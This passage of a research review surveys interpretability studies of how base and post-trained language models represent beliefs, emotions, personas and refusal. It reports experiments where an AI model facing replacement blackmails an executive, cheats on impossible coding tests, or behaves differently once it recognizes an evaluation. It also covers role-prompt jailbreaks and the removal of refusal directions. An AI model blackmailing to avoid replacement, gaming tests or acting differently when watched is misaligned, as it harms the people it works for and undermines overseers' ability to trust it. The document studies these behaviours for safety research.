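Andreas cites a similar result from 2017 on real text, which is much messier. A network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without star ratings, contained a single neuron that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. Fixing the neuron at a high value made the network write favorable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write unfavorable ones.

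A model can represent an agent without being one. The encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it has no consistent beliefs about its toy world, but it can imitate an author who does. Similarly, a base model can represent a blackmailer's plan without planning blackmail itself, as with the lying characters discussed earlier. The distinction is less sharp after post-training, because the model then mostly writes the words and actions of one character, and its representation of that character's motives can affect what it does.

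### What characters believe

Psychologists test children's understanding of belief with stories in which a character misses something important. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to a language model. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true, and those on a smaller group, mostly in the middle layers, predicted with over 80% accuracy whether Noor believed it.

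Steering these heads toward "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. The model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) that belief representations improve with model size and fine-tuning, so these results may overstate what the base model represents.

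The best evidence on base models comes from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The prompts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by the start of a sentence about Anna's belief or about the real cup. Given a few examples, base models from three families completed both kinds of sentence correctly at least 90% of the time. The researchers then searched for small sets of directions that controlled the answer. They copied the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt into another and left the rest unchanged.

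They found that the models store the color separately from the choice between belief and reality. Directions trained to change the color in answers about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% of their full effect on answers about reality, and vice versa. Other directions, at the end of the question, select which color to report. Copying these from a prompt about a different object in a different color switched the answer between blue and red every time, and never introduced the other prompt's color. Removing the directions that select Anna's belief lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on her belief from 96% to 0%. On these short prompts, then, a base model uses the distinction between belief and reality to choose its answer.

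In the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the color word classified each color perfectly as either someone's belief or the real color. But the directions that controlled the answer at that word were the same in both cases, and the model selected between belief and reality elsewhere. The probe result alone could easily have suggested a different mechanism.

The models could also infer beliefs that the text did not state. For example, if Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, Carol should think the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the models' answer in about 99% of cases. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) had already traced a mechanism for this, in which the model refers back to what a character observed to infer what that character believes.

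Post-training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, from 9% to 94%. But the base model reached 99% when the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base model can represent nested beliefs but doesn't use that ability without a cue. Since the prompt also divided the problem into steps, post-training may have taught the model to take those steps by itself.

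Results on ordinary stories are less impressive. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved copies of two families of models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on 192 passages in which someone moves an object and another character either sees the move or misses it. Some passages ended with "Dave thinks the book is in the" and others with "Dave looks for the book in the". When Dave had missed the move, the OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better than chance on the "thinks" version but worse than chance on the "looks for" version, because they expected Dave to look where the book really was. The word "thinks" also made models more likely to choose the old location when Dave had seen the move, so they had probably learned to treat it partly as a sign that someone is wrong. This shortcut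 can't explain the result about Carol, because those prompts contained "thinks" whichever painter she had seen.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 2 beat chance on false-belief tests only after 12.5% of its training data. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size, trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance. For the largest OLMo 2 model, post-training helped most on the difficult version of the test, which omits the word "thinks".

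A model can pass false-belief tests without a representation specific to belief. An old photograph can also show a book in the wrong place, even though photographs have no beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared false beliefs with cases like this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found attention heads that track whether a representation of any kind differs from the current state of the world, and later heads that retrieve the answer. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms just for belief. If it doesn't, a probe for mistaken beliefs might also respond to outdated maps.

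All these studies concern beliefs about simple facts, such as colors and locations. None directly tests whether a base model represents what a character wants, and desires matter at least as much as beliefs for predicting dangerous behavior.

### What characters feel

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They told it not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward. To get a difference-in-means vector for each emotion, they subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for that emotion's stories. Finally, they removed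 from each vector the directions that accounted for half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was the same. The vectors also had a structure familiar from psychology. Their main direction of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and their second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

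To test whether the vectors affected the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, from being trusted "with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of comparisons, and one with a 303-point lead wins about 85%. The steering was strong, at half the average size of an activation. Because it acted on the descriptions, it may have worked by changing how pleasant an activity seemed, as rewriting its description would.

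The researchers also steered the model in two tests of harmful behavior. In the first, the model plays an AI assistant that reads company emails and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The second test measured reward hacking, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. The model was given seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The table gives the rates under steering, with steering strength expressed as a fraction of the average size of an activation.

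| Steering | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Reward hacking (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

Pleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects, since steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering slightly toward anger increased it, but steering strongly toward anger made the assistant tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. In the programming tasks, steering toward desperation could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its text, so someone reading the output would have missed the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything.

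To see what post-training had changed, the researchers applied the same vectors to the Sonnet 4.5 base model. They gave both models neutral and emotionally challenging prompts and measured the vectors' activity just before the assistant's reply. Activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes from the base model to the final one on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts, so post-training shifted the assistant's emotional tone in much the same way on both. The "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors became more active, and the "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" vectors became less active. The two models also had similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that the final model showed a weaker preference for harmful ones.

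This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. The researchers did not compute separate vectors for the base model, so they can't tell whether post-training changed the directions. A correlation of 0.83 would be surprising if the directions had changed completely, but they could have changed partly. The lower correlation on challenging prompts might mean that the final model reacts differently to distress, or that its vectors fit the base model less well on those prompts.

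*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) avoids this problem by computing all 171 vectors in a base model, Gemma 2 27B, from 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors' main direction of variation correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence. The second correlated at 0.67 with arousal, but only in late layers and only with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count that result as replicated. A correlation of 0.48 with valence was already present in the token embeddings, each token's fixed vectors before the model takes context into account, so part of the structure comes from the meanings of individual words. Hollowell did no steering, so the study shows only that emotions are readable in a base model.

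*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) provides some causal evidence about emotions. It applied sparse autoencoders to three models, apparently base versions, as they named the emotion implied by a text. Features for grammar appeared in the earliest layers, then features for topics and situations, and then features for emotions. Turning off some of the late features changed how strongly a model favored particular emotion words, so these features help a model recognize emotions. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also make a base model's characters resort to blackmail.

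Post-training doesn't always make emotions easier to distinguish. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how tightly examples of the same emotion cluster together, on a scale from −1 to 1. After post-training, the score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Comparing models at a single layer can also mislead. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that valence was clear in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and faded later, while in Apertus-8B it appeared only at middle depth.

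### The Assistant Axis

An emotion is only one aspect of a character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for directions that distinguish whole characters, using post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role under five different instructions. They discarded answers that did not fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded the model answering as its usual self, and defined

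Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

This direction was close to the main direction of variation among the roles. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant end, while bards and ghosts were near the opposite end.

Steering along the axis changed how firmly the models kept their usual identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often made models write in a mystical or theatrical style. Prompts that used a role to get around the model's refusals succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without steering, and steering toward the Assistant reduced the harmful answers.

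Constant steering would also affect harmless conversations, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, rescaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum value. If τ is 5 and an activation measures 2 along the axis, the method adds 3v, and if it measures 6, nothing changes. Applied at several layers, this reduced harmful responses to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

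To find out what the axis represents before post-training, the researchers took it from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the Assistant produced more descriptions of supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, more traits such as "friendly" and "helpful", and fewer mentions of a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, which fits the persona selection model described earlier.

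Lu and colleagues also report that the main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model processed answers written by the post-trained model. Two models that understand text would probably group the same answers in similar ways. A better test would be to have the base model write its own answers in each role, compute an axis from those answers, and use it to steer the post-trained model.

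### A concept of itself, or of being tested

Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis becomes associated with being an AI only during post-training. But their openings were about jobs and traits, which usually belong to people. When the Sonnet 4.5 base model was instead given a conversation in which a human asked an assistant how it felt about being withdrawn by Anthropic, the model wrote a reply in which the assistant called itself "an AI assistant created by Anthropic" and said it would accept the decision.

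This shows that the base model had learned about AI assistants and could write as one. To have a concept of itself, it would also have to connect what it had learned with the system producing the text, even when the prompt hadn't assigned it the part of an assistant. Its pretraining text probably included conversations with earlier assistants, and it could continue one of these as it would continue an interview with a politician. Researchers could test for a self-concept by varying the speakers' names and the setting, and checking whether the base model still represents the speaker as an AI when the text gives no reason to.

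In the emotion study, the post-trained model used one set of emotion representations for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. Even after post-training, it did not seem to have a special set for itself. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. If base models do the same, their nearest equivalent of a self may be a representation of whoever is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed representations specific to the Assistant. A model might also represent information about its own abilities differently from emotions.

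Their blackmail experiment also gives some evidence about whether models recognize tests. The researchers had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so aware of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. Either the model became better at recognizing tests between the two versions, or recognizing them came to influence its behavior more. The comparison can't show which happened, or how much the base model could already recognize.

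Pretraining could supply much of the concept of being tested, since books and websites describe exams, undercover inspections and experiments on AI systems. Post-training might then connect the concept to the assistant's decisions. Alternatively, models might learn the signs of an artificial task during reinforcement learning, which gives them many such tasks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a probe on a base model to separate tests from real use, then applying it unchanged to the post-trained version. The test and real-use examples would need to match closely in topic and style, because language models write many test scenarios and the probe could learn to recognize their prose instead. The examples should also include stories about other people taking tests. If the probe responds equally to those, it is detecting the general idea of a test rather than whether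 the current speaker is taking one.

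## Do base models know what is harmful, and who teaches them to refuse?

Base models can usually tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and they represent some moral distinctions, but how often they refuse depends heavily on the prompt. Reliable refusal comes from post-training, mostly from its first stage, in which the model imitates example answers. It is less clear whether that stage creates the mechanism for refusing or reuses one learned in pretraining, and the answer seems to differ between models.

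Recognizing harm, judging an act to be wrong and declining to help are separate abilities. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, but a model can safely discuss it. A farmer who asks which fertilizers explode may have done nothing wrong, but a detailed answer could still hurt people. A model may also decline a request because it doesn't understand it. A model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it recognizes harm.

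### Moral distinctions in base models

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found that BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words, arranges its representations of actions in a way that resembles people's judgments of right and wrong. More recent work compares base models with their post-trained versions.

Yu and colleagues did this for seven pairs of models. For each of five moral concerns, they computed a direction from short descriptions of violations and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled by concern. In every base model, all five directions separated the posts better than chance, but only modestly. They report only that the AUROC was above 0.55 in every case. For each model and concern, they picked the layer with the largest gap between the groups of posts. The average gap ranged from about 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

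Post-training did not consistently widen these gaps. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but it made all five concerns stand out less in Qwen2.5-7B. If post-training were the source of these distinctions, they should have become clearer in every family. The mixed results fit Yu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training selectively alters what pretraining produced.

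A direction that separates moral from neutral text may not be specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 base and post-trained models on 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed in a moral standard, another standard (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) or a merely descriptive quality. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the attention heads that changed a model's moral answers mattered just as much for the other standards. Without that word, they mattered 90% as much for the moral pairs as for pairs involving the other standards. On 400 everyday scenarios, removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' answers for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So the models have a mechanism for evaluating conduct, but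 they seem to use much of it to judge manners and reasoning as well as morality.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed moral representations through 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the end of post-training. A small group of directions, computed from the differences between moral and neutral texts, settled early. After 1,000 training steps, they had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to their form at the end of pretraining. Training on demonstrations then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left them there. Post-training seems to have adjusted a representation that pretraining had built. However, linear probes classified the texts perfectly at every checkpoint, so the task was easy, and much of what settled early may be the meanings of individual words.

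### How often base models refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that refusal begins with post-training.

One explanation is that the pretraining data of the two newer models included answers from earlier chatbots. LLaMA 1 is too old for this to apply, yet it also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 toward refusal, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which they called "incompetent refusals".

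The prompt matters at least as much as the model. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of the refusals were again incompetent. A base model continues a document, and the longer prompt changed the kind of document it was continuing. The 100% figure would be more informative with the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, because a model that keeps claiming not to understand would refuse many of those too.

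Pretraining therefore teaches models what a refusal looks like and that some speakers refuse, but it does not make refusal the normal response to a dangerous request.

### The refusal direction before and after post-training

Arditi and colleagues developed the standard way to measure refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave a "difference-in-means" direction. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions in a standard test, but far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from the activations as the models ran. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. A single direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for most refusals.

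The calculation uses only the harmfulness of the prompts. In a chat model, the harmful prompts are also the ones it is about to refuse, so the difference reflects both the prompt's content and the upcoming refusal. In a base model, which seldom refuses, the difference mostly reflects the content.

Du and colleagues applied this measurement to the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of each version's answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts opened with a refusal phrase.

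| Prompts and intervention | Base | Trained on demonstrations | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, removing the model's own direction | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, removing the base model's direction | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, adding the model's own direction | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, adding the base model's direction | 59% | 85% | 8% |

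Du and colleagues summarize this as "limited forward transferability" from the base model to its post-trained versions, which describes the Instruct model well but not the demonstration-trained model. The base model's direction made the demonstration-trained model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher share than in the base model itself. The demonstration-trained model evidently turns this direction into refusals, as we would expect if the direction represents harmful content and the demonstrations taught the model to refuse such content.

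Removing the base direction had no effect on the demonstration-trained model. This is consistent with the earlier result, because adding a direction can cause refusal even if refusal doesn't depend on it. The model may represent harm in several ways, so that removing one makes little difference. Even with its own direction removed, the model refused 79% of harmful prompts.

The low figure for the Instruct model has at least two explanations. Its refusals may depend on a representation that the base model lacked. Or the Instruct model may need a larger change than Du and colleagues made when they added the base direction at its original length. Testing several strengths would help to separate these explanations, as long as the model still wrote coherent text.

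The table also compares models from two developers, not successive stages of one training process. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, made the demonstration-trained model, and Meta made the Instruct model from the same base. The drop from 85% to 8% could therefore come from differences in the developers' data as well as from the later stages of Meta's training. Even so, the demonstration-trained model's own direction worked fairly well in the Instruct model. Adding it produced refusals on 98% of harmless prompts, and removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%.

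OLMo is more informative about successive training stages because Ai2 has released models from each one. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in the base model and a working refusal direction after training on demonstrations. The direction stayed closely aligned with its final form through preference training and reinforcement learning. Removing it reduced refusals much more in the later models than in the demonstration-trained one. So demonstrations established the direction in OLMo, and the later stages apparently made refusal depend on it more. The same difference appears in the Llama models, where removing the direction lowered refusals to 79% after training on demonstrations and to 1% in the Instruct model.

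Reblitz-Richardson looked for an early form of the refusal direction in OLMo-3's pretraining. The base model's version had a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final model's refusal direction. Unrelated directions with the same pattern of variation would rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor. But the base direction accounts for only 2.4% of the final direction's squared length. The similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so more pretraining was not gradually producing the final direction.

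Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining supplies moral understanding while post-training constructs refusal. The fair figure to compare with the 0.155 is the moral directions' similarity across post-training, which was 0.757. That gap is large, and it is some of the best evidence that post-training constructs refusal. Reblitz-Richardson instead uses the moral directions' similarity of 0.999, which overstates the difference because it compares states within pretraining. By that measure, the precursor of refusal also became stable, with its similarity to its own final form rising from 0.93 to 1.

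However, chat models decide whether to refuse at the end of the chat template, the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the assistant's answer. Models learn the role of these tokens mainly in post-training, so their activations there should change a great deal. A direction that first appears there after post-training could still depend on a representation of harm that the model learned in pretraining and computes elsewhere in the prompt.

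Kissane and colleagues found that adding a chat model's refusal direction to its base model made the base model refuse more, and Du and colleagues also found that directions transfer from post-trained models back to base models. The base model must already be able to turn such a direction into a refusal. This supports selection, but what is selected may be shallow. If the direction mostly raises the probability of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", a base model that had learned those words would respond to it even without a mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

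### Recognizing harm without refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining chat models' activations at two positions in the prompt. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's request, and by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the chat template. A harmful request that the model answered was therefore grouped with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

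The researchers then computed a direction at each position and steered models with each one. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish them, they added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

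The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not a true refusal, since the model hasn't declined to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words. If so, the model might keep answering "No" regardless of how it assesses the request. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B" with their meanings swapped at random, would avoid this problem.

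*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model given requests in English and several Indic languages. Information about harm was clearest in the model's middle layers and shared across languages. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to this information and grew much larger in later layers. This could explain how a model can recognize a dangerous request in several languages but refuse it more reliably in some than in others.

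Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 further versions. The original models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and OLMo. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, it began to plan the robbery. It still refused after the same amount of training on math problems.

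In 84 of the 138 models, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version of Ministral-8B answered 91.7% of them. The researchers applied the original models' harmfulness probes without refitting them, and every probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 at the last token of the request. At the last token of the template, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. Models that lost more separation at that token answered more harmful requests.

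These results are less clear-cut on requests from other sources, where the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the template. Probes at the two positions also make different mistakes. In the original models, the probe at the template flagged at least 97% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless ones designed to look harmful. The probe at the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and no more than 6% of those harmless ones. The template position appears to track the model's inclination to refuse, including its inclination to refuse harmless requests.

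A probe that detected long requests, which has nothing to do with harm, also separated them less clearly at the template, so part of the change there is a general effect of training on new answers. But the study rules out the simple explanation that a model starts helping with harmful requests because it can no longer tell them from harmless ones.

In at least some models, judging an act wrong seems to be separate from recognizing harm and from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests and measured how much its answers changed. Swapping the moral directions produced about two-thirds of the full effect on the model's moral judgments but about a quarter of the full effect on refusal, and a single direction for harm accounted for nearly all of that quarter. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals but barely changed the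 model's moral judgments. A model could therefore answer a harmful request and still judge the request wrong.

This experiment covered one small model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B were unclear. Reblitz-Richardson also reports a cosine similarity of only 0.10 between the directions for refusing and for judging in OLMo-3, and describes this as active separation. But activity at that position varies along only about 15 effective dimensions, and two random directions in a 15-dimensional space would be at least this close to a right angle nearly 30% of the time. The low similarity is consistent with the two directions being independent and doesn't show that training pushed them apart.

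### How the training method affects refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach each of three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first trained the model to imitate example answers. The second trained it to imitate answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, trained it to imitate preferred answers and made rejected ones less likely. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that got a harmful answer. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

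| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5%, 6.0% | 72.1%, 0.4% | 33.3%, 17.2% |
| Example answers | 34.3%, 59.6% | 31.0%, 36.0% | 7.4%, 62.4% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 6.7%, 42.8% | 7.9%, 0.8% | 4.3%, 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2%, 34.4% | 0.0%, 31.6% | 3.8%, 32.0% |

Plain imitation made the models safer but also taught them to refuse many harmless prompts, probably because those prompts resemble dangerous ones. The version of Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost none of the harmless prompts and still gave few harmful answers. Both versions came from the same base model, so the base may already have had the information needed to tell the prompts apart, and plain imitation may only have failed to connect that information to refusal. ORPO produced the fewest harmful answers overall, but its results reflect the data as well as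 the method, because it needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of prompts.

The three methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three model families, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the middle layers after plain imitation or ORPO, whereas after training with reasoning the gap grew gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models trained with reasoning compute refusal in a distinct way.

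It may instead postpone the same computation. A model that has learned to reason before answering doesn't have to determine whether to refuse by the end of the prompt. Measuring the directions again at the end of the reasoning, just before the model refuses or helps, would show whether they become more alike. Reblitz-Richardson's observation that GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, can move toward or away from refusing as it reasons fits this explanation.

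*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers started with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had already learned from demonstrations. They trained these models further with several variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Then they steered the resulting models with refusal directions taken from the models before DPO. The old directions still worked after every variant except one, in which the researchers had steered the models against refusal while training them on the preferred answers.

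The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version separately from the base model, so each had to learn its own way of refusing. The models that Bhalla and colleagues trained could already refuse, and preference training could change how often they refused without replacing the mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the angles of directions, while Bhalla and colleagues tested the directions' effects. Du and colleagues' results show that a direction can strongly affect a model whose own direction points a different way.

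Preference training can make a model less safe. With ordinary DPO on Dolci, a public set of preferences, the average safety score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.849 to 0.758. The other three models also became less safe after DPO, although the largest was trained on a different set of preferences. Bhalla and colleagues found that some of the preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests. When they changed the training objective to give extra weight to refusal, the four models scored between 0.917 and 0.957. The old refusal directions kept working in both cases, so preference training changed how often the models refused but left their internal representation of refusal largely usable.

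The effect of preference training can also depend on a model's pretraining data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models given different data at the end of pretraining refused at similar rates after training on demonstrations, but at different rates after the same DPO training.

Research on toxic language offers a parallel. In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how DPO makes a model write fewer insults and obscenities. Before this training, the model contained vectors that promoted toxic words when something in the text activated them. According to Du and colleagues' summary, DPO did not remove these vectors, but made many small changes across the network that together kept the model's activations from triggering them as strongly. The model then wrote toxic text less often, though it could still produce it.

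## What happens to these concepts when the pretraining text is changed?

To find out which pretraining text a concept came from, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can only show that the concept existed before alignment training. Few groups have retrained models this way. Their results show that removing the documents that teach dangerous knowledge can keep it out of a model. Removing toxic or harmful text is less successful, and can leave the model with a less distinct representation of toxicity. Adding documents about well-behaved AI changes how a base model predicts an AI assistant will act.

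Experiments that remove pretraining text need different controls from those that add it. A filtered model has to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, or it may do worse because it saw less text. Researchers also have to test the filtered model on neighboring subjects, since a filter for bioweapons can easily delete ordinary medical text. When researchers add documents, the best comparison is a model trained on the same amount of similar text without the feature of interest. The test questions should also differ from the added documents, or the model may only be repeating them.

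### Dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the others.

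On the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

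The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing kind of biology, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it. Circuit breaking, the post-training method used for comparison, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working under fine-tuning, even when the text was from Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the post-trained models had kept the knowledge and that the filtered ones had never acquired it.

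However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked particular facts but could still understand biology and use what they read. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Two later reviews, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), make a similar distinction between broad fields of knowledge and narrower behaviors.

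Missing knowledge doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that refusal training generalized better in the filtered models than in an unfiltered one.

### Toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued for adding toxic text. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They measured the overlap of concept i as

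Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

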